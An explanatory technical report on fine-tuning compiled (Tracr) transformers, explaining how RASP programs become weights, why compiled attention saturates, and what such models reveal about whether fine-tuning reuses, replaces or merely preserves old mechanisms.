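# Fine-tuning compiled transformers: what models with a known program show about reuse and replacement

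## Why study fine-tuning in a model whose program is already known?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Training normally sets these weights by gradually adjusting them to fit a large body of data, and nobody can simply read from them how the resulting model works. For a compiled transformer, a researcher instead writes a short program, and a compiler translates it into weights that carry it out, without any training. Most of this work uses the compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) released and described in *Tracr*.

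Fine-tuning is the further training by which developers adapt a finished model to a new task. The model may learn the task by reusing an old mechanism or by building another. Compiled models help researchers study which of these happens, because the researcher knows the old mechanism exactly and can look for it after fine-tuning.

Few researchers have studied fine-tuning in compiled models. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023). In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, they fine-tuned compiled models alongside small models trained on data and concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. Most of their compiled-model results are in an appendix. Other groups use compiled models for different purposes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*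 (2026) presents a benchmark of 84 circuits, derived from Tracr models, on which language-model agents have to explain what each component does. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) is closer to fine-tuning a compiled model, but it trains an ordinary pretrained language model to imitate the internal states of a compiled one.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The *residual stream* is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own and is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.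 Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, information stays there until a later layer cancels it. A number that an early layer wrote can therefore still be present at the end, even if no later layer used it.

Layers come in two types, which alternate. An attention layer contains several *attention heads* working in parallel, and a head moves information from one token position to another. If $x$ is the matrix with one row for each position, the head first computes an attention pattern

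$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{\top}),$$

in which the matrix $W_{QK}$ gives a score to every pair of positions and the softmax function turns each row of scores into proportions that sum to one. The head then adds $A\,x\,W_{OV}$ to the residual stream. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to and where in the stream it puts the copy. Where to look and what to fetch are thus separate matters, with separate weights, and fine-tuning can change one and leave the other alone.

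The other type of layer is the *MLP*, short for multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. The two-layer version computes $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$. The first matrix produces the values of a set of hidden neurons, the function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the second matrix combines the results into a vector that the layer adds to the stream.

One of the example programs that Lindner and colleagues compiled uses both types of layer to compute, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An MLP layer marks every "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. The weights of that layer and head, together with their activations (the values they compute when the model runs on a given input), form the program's *mechanism*. A mechanism is the set of weights and activations that carries out a particular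 computation in a model. Researchers also use the term *circuit*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and formally defines a circuit as any part of the graph that contains at least one path from input to output.

Mechanisms in trained networks are seldom so easy to isolate, partly because of *superposition*, the storage of more features than a model has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A 100-dimensional space can hold at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so some directions must overlap once features outnumber dimensions, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The overlap causes interference, which a network can tolerate if only a few features are active at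 a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks. It makes mechanisms harder to isolate because changing one feature's direction disturbs the features that overlap with it.

*Fine-tuning* can mean several things in practice. Jain and colleagues restrict the word to continued training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) often ten to a thousand times lower than in the original training. Making small adjustments to a pretrained model gives some reason to expect that its original mechanisms survive, but doesn't establish whether they produce the new answers.

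### Reuse, replacement and persistence

This report uses four terms to distinguish the possible outcomes. *Reuse* means that, after fine-tuning, the new answer still depends causally on what the old mechanism computes. *Replacement* means that the model computes the new answer without the old mechanism. *Persistence* means that the old mechanism still runs after fine-tuning, whether or not the new answer depends on it. One form of reuse is a *wrapper*, a small, localized change learned on top of the old mechanism that transforms its output. In the notation of Jain and colleagues, if the old mechanism computes a function $f$, the fine-tuned model computes $g \circ f$, and $g$ is the wrapper. For instance, a model that can count one letter might learn to add a constant to that count.

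People easily mistake persistence for reuse. Suppose a museum guard clicks a hand counter for every visitor, and one day the director asks the office for the daily ticket income. The office might multiply the guard's count by the ticket price, which would be reuse, with the multiplication as the wrapper. Or it might add up the receipts in the till, which would be replacement. The guard keeps clicking either way, so an accurate tally in the evening shows that the old count persists but not where the income figure came from. The income figure itself may not help either, since both methods give the same sum on any day when everybody pays full price. One can find out by adding fifty clicks to the counter and seeing whether the reported income goes up.

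If a researcher can read the old count off the residual stream of a fine-tuned model, the old mechanism persists. To find out whether the model uses that count to produce the new answer, the researcher has to intervene on the count. A mechanism can persist without being used, though reuse requires at least part of it to persist.

The distinction matters in practice because developers fine-tune models to suppress unwanted behaviour as well as to add skills. Jain and colleagues describe three things that might happen to an unwanted ability: the model learns a minimal transformation of it, loses it, or comes to rely more on another ability. In the first case the ability is still present but hidden, and they warn that later fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task could accidentally expose it.

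### The ground-truth problem

Studies of ordinary language models have reached different conclusions about what fine-tuning does. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. It traced this ability to 72 attention heads and tested the same heads, unchanged, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. The heads alone recovered between 88% and 97% of each version's accuracy, which is good evidence for reuse. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about models' tendency to give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. The heads responsible for this tendency exist before a model is trained as an assistant, and that training seems to change when and how strongly the model uses them.

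Other researchers have found much larger changes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose mathematical tasks that their models did badly before fine-tuning. They found that the connections in the circuits changed at two to three times the rate of the components, and they describe the result as a new circuit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits step by step through the fine-tuning of two larger models and found that they moved to other components, even on a task where accuracy started above 85%.

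Some of this disagreement must come from the tasks. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model that already does a task well needs less rebuilding. But some of it may come from the methods, because in all four studies the original circuit is itself a hypothesis. Researchers usually find a circuit by replacing the signals outside a candidate part of the network with signals from another input, or with averages or zeros, and checking whether the output is preserved. Faithfulness measures how well it is preserved. A high score shows that the candidate can do the job under those conditions, but doesn't rule out that another candidate could too.

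Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, and then enumerated every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. They acknowledge that language models are very different from this network, but say that anyone who thinks this ambiguity disappears with size has to show it.

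A worse circuit can also get a higher faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four standard discovery methods had produced on pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the full model's answers on fresh prompts. In a parallel test on small models with known mechanisms, a worse candidate sometimes scored higher than the circuit the model was built to contain.

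Comparing two circuits is also difficult because the result can depend on how ties are broken. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from two versions of a model that predicts steps in simple proofs, an ordinary version and one with 75% of its weights held at zero. They measured the overlap between the two circuits' ten most important attention heads on a scale from 0 (no shared heads) to 1 (identical sets). For the same models and extracted circuits, the overlap was 0.666 when they broke ties between equally scored heads by list order and about 0.028 when they broke ties at random. A researcher who compares circuits from before and after fine-tuning, which Sheng and Fu did not do, has to make the same kind of choice.

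A claim that fine-tuning changed a circuit in an ordinary model thus rests on comparing two guesses. If 85 circuits fit equally well before training, a search may return one of them before and a different one after, even if the model still uses the same circuit. Redundancy can also hide a pathway that the model does use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes run several interchangeable pathways for the same task, in which case disabling one that the model normally uses may have no visible effect. Prakash and colleagues avoided part of the problem by taking a single circuit from the original model and testing it in the fine-tuned models, but that circuit was itself an inference. When they ran new searches in the two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, they found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72.

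### What a known program adds

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists compiled programs among the ways to obtain models with ground-truth explanations, which are correct by construction and can be used to check whether an interpretation is right. Such explanations are also useful for studying training. A researcher can subtract the old weights from the new ones in any model to see what changed, but in a compiled model they also know, without guessing, what each old weight was for.

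Knowing a model's program lets researchers forecast, before training starts, whether fine-tuning will reuse or replace a mechanism. For example, suppose a compiled model that counts the letter "a" is about to be fine-tuned to count "b". The researcher knows which head finds the "a"s and where in the residual stream the count is stored. After fine-tuning, changing the stored count of "a" should change the answer about "b" if the model reused its counter, but not if it replaced it. The researcher can then check the forecast without any dispute over what the old mechanism was. The fine-tuned model is no longer a known program, so its new parts still need interpreting, but in an ordinary model the original mechanism would be unknown too.

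Researchers have begun to make such forecasts for ordinary models. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) use a model's weights before fine-tuning, and a brief trial run on 1% of the training data, to estimate which neurons will matter afterward. They judge the method largely by whether fine-tuning works better when restricted to the neurons it picks. They have not tried it on a compiled model, but one with a handful of components would allow a stricter test, because a researcher could check the prediction for each component.

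A compiled model's program is known, but its weights look unlike learned ones. They are sparse, and each variable has its own direction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that compiled models often have more layers and wider embeddings than they need. How such a model behaves under fine-tuning may therefore depend as much on the compiler as on fine-tuning itself.

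## How does a RASP program become transformer weights?

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* as an abstract model of transformers, similar to what finite automata provide for recurrent networks. A RASP program can only use steps that a transformer can carry out. For example, it can't contain a loop that runs for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes RASP as a language for specifying transformer weights in readable form, and points out that short RASP programs define functions that transformers can easily represent.

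Weiss and colleagues used RASP mainly to work out how many layers and heads a task needs. They did not cover how to produce the weights, a step that Tracr supplies. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how Friedman and colleagues later worked in the opposite direction, constraining transformers so that training produces a model that people can read as a program.

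### The operations of RASP

A *sequence operation* is a function that turns the input sequence into another sequence of the same length. RASP provides two basic ones, `tokens` and `indices`, and programmers build everything else from them. On the input "hey", `tokens` gives [h, e, y] and `indices` gives the position numbers [0, 1, 2]. In a compiled model, the residual stream holds the values of a sequence operation, one at each position.

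An *elementwise operation* applies the same function at every position separately, so `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3] on "hey". It corresponds to an MLP layer.

To move information between positions, a program uses *select* and then *aggregate*. Select compares two sequence operations. The first supplies the keys, which are the values at the positions to look at, and the second supplies the queries, which are the values at the positions doing the looking. The result is a *selector*, a grid that says which positions each position looks at. For example, `select(indices, indices, <)` makes each position look at all earlier ones. On "hey" it gives

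$$\begin{pmatrix} F & F & F \\ T & F & F \\ T & T & F \end{pmatrix},$$

with one row for each position doing the looking and one column for each position to look at. A selector compiles to an attention pattern.

Aggregate takes a selector and a sequence operation and averages the selected values in each row. With the selector above, aggregating `indices + 1` gives [0, 1, 1.5]. The first position selects nothing and receives the default value 0, the second receives 1, and the third receives the average of 1 and 2. Aggregate corresponds to the matrix $W_{OV}$, the part of an attention head that fetches and writes information.

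*Selector width* counts the selected positions in each row, which gives [0, 1, 2] here. Tracr compiles it to an attention head followed by an MLP layer, because no single part of a transformer does the counting.

### A program that counts the letter "a"

Jain and colleagues print the program behind their compiled counter, the model that they later fine-tuned to count "b". With its variables renamed for readability, it is:

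```
is_a    = (tokens == "a")
find_a  = select(is_a, indices, ==)
count   = selector_width(find_a)
self    = select(indices, indices, ==)
output  = aggregate(self, count)
```

The first line marks every "a" with 1 and every other letter with 0. On the input "abaca", `is_a` is [1, 0, 1, 0, 1].

The second line, oddly, compares these marks with position numbers. Each position selects the letters whose mark equals its index. The first position has index 0, so it selects the letters marked 0, which are those other than "a". The second has index 1, so it selects the "a"s, which are marked 1. Every later position has an index of 2 or more, which matches no mark, so it selects nothing. On "abaca", `count` is therefore [2, 3, 0, 0, 0].

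The count of "a" thus appears at the second position, whichever letter is there, and the first position holds the number of letters that are not "a". The attention map that Jain and colleagues publish for the compiled model is consistent with this, since the second token attends to the "a"s. Anyone looking for the old count after fine-tuning has to check the second position, because the other positions never contained it.

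The program also requires positions to attend to later positions. Most language models use *causal* attention, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. With causal attention, the second position could attend only to the first two letters, so its count could never exceed 2. RASP uses attention in both directions by default. Tracr can compile for either kind, but this program works only with two-way attention.

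The last two lines add nothing to the calculation. The selector `self` makes each position attend only to itself, so the final aggregate copies the count to the same position under a new name. If a compiled model follows the program exactly, its residual stream ends up with two copies of the count. In a causal test, changing the first copy after the model has made the second would therefore not change the answer.

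### Tracing the program and listing its values

Lindner and colleagues divide compilation into six steps. The user supplies the program, the vocabulary and the maximum length of the input.

Tracr first traces the program into a graph in which each operation is a node and arrows show which operations depend on which. In the counter, `tokens` leads to `is_a`. The selector `find_a` depends on both `is_a` and `indices`, and it leads to `count`, which leads to `output`.

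In the second step, Tracr works through the graph and lists the values each sequence operation can take. The lists are finite because the vocabulary and the input length are both limited. Jain and colleagues used the first nine letters of the alphabet as the vocabulary for this task. If the maximum length were five letters, `tokens` would have nine possible values, `indices` five, `is_a` two, and `count` six (0 to 5). Tracr builds the lists with simple rules that include every possible value and sometimes values that cannot occur.

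The compiler needs these lists to decide how to store each variable. The default encoding is *categorical*, also called one-hot, in which a variable has one dimension for each possible value. The dimension for the current value contains 1 and the others contain 0, so a count of 3 becomes [0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0]. In the other encoding, *numerical*, a variable has a single dimension that contains its value.

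Averaging works for numerical encodings but not for categorical ones, because half of the vector for "a" plus half of the vector for "b" is not the vector for any letter. Selectors, however, accept only categorical keys and queries, so the marks in `is_a` take up two dimensions in the counter, one for 0 and one for 1, although a single number would hold the same information.

The printed program doesn't specify a numerical encoding, so its count is categorical too. To add one to that count, a wrapper on top of the counter would have to move the 1 to the next dimension, with a rule for each value the count can take. With a numerical count, it would only have to add a constant to one number.

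### Translating operations into layers

In the third step, Tracr translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and pairs of select and aggregate become attention blocks. According to DeepMind's guide to the compiler, Tracr calculates the weights directly, without the gradual adjustment (gradient descent) by which networks normally learn.

An MLP with categorical input and output works as a lookup table. For `is_a`, the hidden layer has one neuron for each letter, and only the neuron for the current letter is active. The second weight matrix contains the table. Its row for "a" writes to the dimension that represents 1, and the other eight rows write to the dimension that represents 0. A function of two variables needs a hidden neuron for every pair of values, so nine letters and five positions would require 45 neurons.

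If the input is numerical, the first layer sorts it into ranges and the second layer assigns an output to each range. The possible values are known in advance, so Tracr can place the ranges around them and keep the error small.

For attention, the compiler starts from a table of scores, $\tilde{W}_{QK}$. Each score is 1 if a query value and a key value satisfy the selector's condition, and 0 otherwise. In `find_a`, the query can be any of five indices and the key can be either of two marks, so the table has ten scores. Only two are non-zero, those for index 0 with mark 0 and index 1 with mark 1, and they determine where the head attends.

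These scores alone would give the wrong result when a selector selects nothing. After the softmax, each row sums to one, so a head always attends to something. If every score in a row were 0, the head would spread its attention evenly over the whole input, and "select nothing" would have the same effect as "select everything". To prevent this, Tracr requires every input to start with an extra beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS. This token has no index, and the first letter after it has index 0.

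The compiler then adds a score for BOS and multiplies everything by a large number:

$$W_{QK} = T^{-1}\left(\tilde{W}_{QK} + \beta\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{bos}}^{\top}\right).$$

Here $x_{\text{one}}$ is the direction of a dimension that contains 1 at every position, and $x_{\text{bos}}$ is the direction that marks the BOS token. Together they set the score of BOS to $\beta$ at every position. With $\beta = 1/2$, BOS scores less than a selected token and more than an unselected one, so it receives attention only if the selector has selected nothing else. With $\beta = 1$, it ties with the selected tokens and always receives a share of the attention.

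The factor $T^{-1}$ is the *inverse temperature*, which Tracr sets to 100 by default. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a token that scores 1 more than another receives only $e \approx 2.7$ times as much attention. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises that ratio to $e^{100}$, about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. Unselected tokens then receive almost no attention and the selected ones share it equally, as the averaging in RASP requires.

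### Counting with an average

Selector width is harder to translate because attention averages values instead of adding them. If a head attended only to the "a"s and averaged their marks, it would get 1 whether there were three "a"s or thirty. Tracr gets around this by measuring how much attention is left for BOS.

It sets $\beta = 1$, so that BOS ties with the selected tokens. If the selector selects $w$ tokens, then $w + 1$ tokens share the attention equally, and each receives $1/(1+w)$. The head fetches a value of 1 from BOS and nothing from the letters, so it writes

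$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

to the residual stream. The MLP layer that follows recovers the count from $w = 1/x - 1$. At the second position of "abaca", three "a"s and BOS share the attention, so BOS receives 1/(1+3) = 0.25. The MLP layer then calculates 1/0.25 − 1 = 3.

The table shows the same calculation at every position.

| Letter | Index | Letters selected | Attention to BOS | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
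| a | 0 | b, c | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | 1 | a, a, a | 1/4 | 3 |
| a | 2 | none | 1 | 0 |
| c | 3 | none | 1 | 0 |
| a | 4 | none | 1 | 0 |

The calculation depends on the high inverse temperature. If it were 1 instead of 100, the two unselected letters at the second position would receive some of the attention. BOS would receive about 0.211 instead of 0.25, and the formula would give a count of about 3.74.

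In practice the MLP layer sorts its input $x$ into ranges instead of dividing. For inputs of up to five letters, the only possible values of $x$ are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, and each stands for one count. The values get closer together as the count rises. One of Jain and colleagues' sample inputs has 46 letters, six of them "a", so the attention to BOS is 1/7. To tell 45 "a"s from 46 in an input of that length, the layer would have to distinguish 1/46 from 1/47, which differ by less than 0.0005. A small change in the attention therefore distorts a large count more than a small one.

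Weiss and colleagues showed how to build selector width from select and aggregate. This takes one attention head if the input has a BOS token. Otherwise, the program has to use the first letter as the reference point, and it needs a second head to correct for whether the selector had selected that letter anyway.

They tested this prediction by training transformers to report how often each letter occurs in the input. Without a BOS token, models with two heads averaged 99.9% accuracy, and models with one head averaged 91.9%. With a BOS token, a model with one head reached 100%, and its attention pattern matched the one in the RASP program, although it was trained only on the answers. Ordinary training can therefore produce a similar way of counting, even if the weights look different from Tracr's.

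### Assembling the model

In the fourth step, Tracr assigns the translated blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers must alternate, and each block must come after the blocks whose results it uses. Finding the smallest model that meets these conditions is a hard optimization problem, so Tracr uses an approximate method based on the longest path from the input to each node. The resulting order is always correct, but the model may have more layers than it needs.

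These rules give the counter three blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer:

| Block | Attention layer | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | idle | marks the "a"s |
| 1 | selects the "a"s and measures the attention to BOS | turns that measurement into a count |
| 2 | copies the count to the output | idle |

This fits the model that Jain and colleagues describe, which has three blocks with one attention head each. Their attention map, which shows the second token attending to the "a"s, comes from Block 1. The idle layers exist only because the architecture requires every block to contain both an attention layer and an MLP layer. They contribute nothing to the answer, but they are part of the network that a researcher would later fine-tune.

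The fifth step builds the residual stream. Tracr gives every variable its own set of dimensions, so the variables occupy perpendicular subspaces. In DeepMind's description, the first node might write to the first five components of the vector and the second node to the next five. For inputs of up to five letters, the counter would need two dimensions for `is_a`, six for `count` and six for the copy in `output`.

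A compiled model can use most of its dimensions to represent the input. The compiled version of Lindner and colleagues' program for the fraction of "x"s has 14 dimensions, of which 12 represent the input and two hold variables that the program calculates.

A variable keeps its subspace through the whole network, even if only one layer reads it. So in the compiled counter, the marks in `is_a` are still there at the end, although only Block 1 uses them.

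The sixth step turns the design into ordinary weight matrices. Until then, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a name such as "tokens:a". Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to the assembly language that ordinary compilers produce before machine code. To produce the weights, Tracr merges the components that run side by side, splits $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ into the separate matrices that standard transformer code uses, and adjusts their sizes to fit. The model has no normalization layers, which rescale the residual stream in most language models.

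The compiled model runs like any other transformer. In DeepMind's guide, a model compiled from a program that reverses its input receives BOS followed by 1, 2 and 3, and outputs BOS followed by 3, 2 and 1.

### A program that finds the fifth-largest letter

Jain and colleagues compiled a second program, which they call the max-identifier. It finds the fifth-largest letter in the input, in an ordering that treats "a" as the largest letter, "b" as the next largest and so on. Again with renamed variables, it is:

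```
ahead      = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank       = selector_width(ahead)
is_fifth   = (rank == 4)
find_fifth = select(is_fifth, indices, ==)
output     = aggregate(find_fifth, tokens)
```

The first line makes each letter select the input letters that come before it in the alphabet, and the second counts them. Jain and colleagues give the sample input b, d, a, f, h, m, x, p, q, n, for which `rank` is [1, 2, 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 7, 8, 6]. Four of these letters come before "h" alphabetically, so `is_fifth` marks "h" with 1 and the others with 0.

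The fourth line compares marks and indices in the same way as the counter. The second position has index 1, so it selects the letter marked 1 and fetches "h", the correct answer. The first position has index 0 and selects the other nine letters. Because letters are categorical, averaging them produces a meaningless mixture with one ninth of each. This breaks Tracr's rule that a head fetching categorical values must never attend to more than one token, but it is harmless as long as nobody reads the answer from the first position.

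The compiled model again has three blocks. Block 0 ranks the letters by computing selector width with one attention head and one MLP layer. Block 1's MLP layer marks the letter whose rank is 4, and Block 2's attention head reads that letter out. Jain and colleagues call the first stage sorting, although the model never puts the letters in order. Lindner and colleagues' sorting program starts with a similar count but then moves every token to the position its count indicates.

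The two programs differ in how much their attention heads depend on each other. In the counter, the head in Block 1 selects the "a"s and the head in Block 2 only copies the result. In the max-identifier, the second working head can find the right letter only if the first has ranked the letters correctly. Changing the ranking can therefore make the answer wrong even if the second working head's weights stay the same.

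Repeated letters can also break the program. If two letters tie for fourth place, each has three letters ahead of it and the next letter has five. No letter has rank 4, so the second position selects nothing. Jain and colleagues avoided this by drawing the letters for the task without repeats.

Training does not always arrive at this sort of solution. Weiss and colleagues wrote a sorting program in RASP that needs two layers, but transformers with one layer learned the same task and averaged 99.0% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for those with two. The one-layer models had fairly uniform attention, and had apparently learned to count the occurrences of each token and work out the sorted order from the totals, which is possible because the alphabet is limited. Similarly, the max-identifier's ranking is only one way a transformer could do its task.

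### What Tracr leaves out of RASP

The main RASP feature that Tracr excludes is combining selectors with "and", "or" and "not". In RASP, a programmer can make each position select the tokens that match its own letter or come earlier in the input. A single attention head has no general way to combine selectors like this.

If the compiler added the scores of the two selectors, a token that met both conditions would score 2, a token that met one would score 1, and the rest would score 0. After multiplication by 100, tokens with a score of 200 would take nearly all the attention from those with 100, so the head would compute "and" instead of "or". Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of scores solves the problem in general if the variables have separate subspaces. "And" does work by itself if the BOS score is set between 1 and 2, but the resulting scores are unsuitable for building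 further combinations. Lindner and colleagues therefore left out combinations of selectors, except in simple cases where both selectors compare the same variables.

Programmers can get around the restriction by creating a variable whose values are pairs, such as a letter together with its position, and selecting on that. This makes the model larger, because each pair needs its own dimension, and nine letters and five positions make 45 pairs. The model also needs an additional MLP layer to form the pairs, so a single selector in the program would no longer correspond to a single attention head. Tracr leaves this rewriting to the programmer for both reasons.

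Sometimes a simpler solution works. The sorting program of Weiss and colleagues combines selectors to handle repeated values. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the position to each value, so that no two are equal. Changes like this let them compile programs for all the tasks in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

Unlike RASP, Tracr also requires an encoding for each variable, which is categorical unless the program declares another. Every input must begin with BOS, which is optional in RASP.

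Other limits come from RASP itself. A selector either selects a token or does not, so a program cannot give one token slightly more attention than another. A program also outputs a definite value at each position, whereas a language model outputs probabilities for the next token. Many of the circuits researchers have found in language models work by raising or lowering those probabilities. RASP cannot currently express such calculations, though Lindner and colleagues think an extended version could.

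## Can a compiled model be trained further at all?

A compiled transformer consists of the same operations as any other, so standard software can calculate its gradients and adjust its weights, but it won't necessarily learn. Gradient descent moves each weight according to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. In a compiled model, small changes to many of the weights have no effect, while small changes to a few have an enormous effect. Jain and colleagues found that training was unstable, with spikes in the gradient, and changed both the weights and the training procedure to deal with it.

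### Saturated attention

Attention is *saturated* when it is so close to all-or-nothing that its gradient is almost zero. The following calculation estimates how saturated a Tracr model's attention is by applying the standard derivative of softmax to Tracr's default settings. The calculation doesn't come from the papers on Tracr or on fine-tuning.

Suppose a position gives token $j$ the score $s_j$, which softmax turns into the attention weight $a_j$. If $L$ is the error that training tries to reduce, and $g_j = \partial L/\partial a_j$ is the effect on it of attending more to token $j$, then

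$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k\Big).$$

The bracket compares attending to token $j$ with what the head currently does, and it can be any ordinary size. The factor in front is the attention the token already receives, so a token with almost no attention gets almost no gradient, however useful attending to it would be.

With the default inverse temperature of 100, a selected token scores 100 and an unselected one scores 0. If the selector selects one token, the weight of an unselected token is

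$$a \approx \frac{e^{0}}{e^{100}} = e^{-100} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44},$$

and the gradient that could raise its score is smaller than usual by the same factor. Ten thousand training steps at a learning rate of 0.1 would multiply this by only 1,000, while the score would have to rise by nearly 100 to matter. Many processors would not even register the gradient. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest number stored at full precision is about $10^{-38}$, and hardware often rounds anything smaller to zero.

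The compiled counter's second position, which attends to the "a"s, therefore can't gradually start attending to the "b"s. Changing the first MLP layer to mark "b" instead of "a" has the same problem, even though it would mean changing only two rows of a lookup table. The training signal for the "b" row passes back through the attention scores of the "b"s, so it shrinks by the same factor.

Training can still shift attention among tokens that tie for the highest score. At the second position of "abaca", where BOS has a quarter of the attention, the derivative of its share with respect to its own score is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The idle attention head in Block 0 is also unsaturated if all its scores are 0, because it then attends evenly to everything. With 46 letters and BOS, each token receives about 0.02 of the attention. This unused head is therefore easier to redirect than the one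 that counts.

The counter doesn't need such extreme saturation to work. With a score gap of $s$ and $u$ unselected letters, the formula for selector width returns $w + u\,e^{-s}$ instead of the true count $w$. For the 46-letter sample with six "a"s, an inverse temperature of 10 would give 6.002, which the MLP layer would still read as 6. The gradient factor would be about $10^{39}$ times larger than at 100. Jain and colleagues don't give the inverse temperature in their training details, so it is unclear whether they kept the default. Their choice affects how much their results can show about fine-tuning in general.

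### Zeros, steps and missing normalization

Exact zeros can block learning too. If the two matrices that make up a head's $W_{OV}$ are both zero, as they could be in an idle layer, changing either one alone leaves their product at zero. Both gradients are then zero, and the head stays idle throughout training. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves a related result: in a simplified transformer without softmax, under a particular initialization, weight blocks that start at zero have zero gradient and remain zero throughout training.

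The hidden neurons in the MLP layers are a further obstacle, because an inactive neuron passes back no gradient. If every letter is common, this slows learning in the lookup table that marks the "a"s but doesn't stop it. But Tracr sometimes lists values that can never occur, and a neuron for one of these would never be active, so it would never learn.

The layer that converts attention into a count has a different problem. Lindner and colleagues have it sort its input into ranges, so the count is constant within each range and changes abruptly at the boundaries. Within a range, a slight shift in the attention to BOS doesn't change the count, and no gradient reaches the attention head, even for the tied tokens that could otherwise share attention differently. These neurons can't produce a true jump, so each boundary is a steep ramp, and an input that lands on it produces a very large gradient.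 This may be one source of the spikes that Jain and colleagues saw, although they attribute the spikes to the weights being sparse.

A Tracr model also has no layer normalization to limit how much a sudden change in one layer disturbs the next. Adding it afterwards would interfere with the program. The counter relies on the exact size of a number, such as 1/4 for a count of three, and normalization would rescale that number depending on everything else in the residual stream.

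Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, added normalization to a hand-built transformer by storing every value together with its negative, so that the average was always zero. The values could be rescaled because the model's decisions depend only on the sign of its output, but the values in a Tracr counter can't be rescaled in this way.

### How Jain and colleagues trained their models

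Jain and colleagues added a little random noise to all the compiled weights, so that fewer of them were exactly zero. They give the noise as $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.001)$, which would change a typical weight by about 0.03 if 0.001 is the variance, as the notation usually implies, or by about 0.001 if it is the standard deviation. They report that the noise reduced the gradient spikes without any loss of performance.

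Adding noise lets idle layers start learning, because their matrices are no longer exactly zero. It does little about saturation, since changes of this size are small next to a score gap of 100. It also means that fine-tuning did not start from exactly the model Tracr produced. The noisy model still ran the program and gave the right answers, but it also had many weak connections that nobody had designed. The original circuit is still known, in that a researcher can say what each large weight does. However, a comparison of weights before and after fine-tuning has to start from the noisy model, and fine-tuning could strengthen a connection that only the noise created.

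Their other main change was to use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which moves each weight in proportion to a running total of its recent gradients. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, the usual choice for transformers, also divide each step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A weight whose gradients have been nearly zero can then take a disproportionately large step when a larger gradient arrives, which makes sparse models prone to instability. Adam wouldn't solve the saturation problem either, because it adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the number it divides by, so a gradient of $10^{-44}$ would still barely move the weight.

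The optimizer influences which parts of the starting circuit change. SGD changes weights with large gradients the most, so parts of the program with tiny gradients tend to survive whether or not they are useful. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their data-trained models with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer, so any difference between compiled and data-trained models could come partly from the optimizer.

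Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with 96 examples per step. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 2,000 steps and then fell to about a hundredth of its peak. This warm-up doesn't change the starting weights, but it makes an early spike less likely to wreck the program before the model has learned anything.

Jain and colleagues tried peak learning rates of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$, $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$. The choice can affect how well the models learn and what happens to the old program. For a model trained on data, a learning rate can be called small relative to the one used in pretraining. A compiled model has no pretraining rate to compare with, and knowing its starting circuit exactly doesn't determine how large a step still counts as fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues instead labelled the rates by what is common for SGD in other networks.

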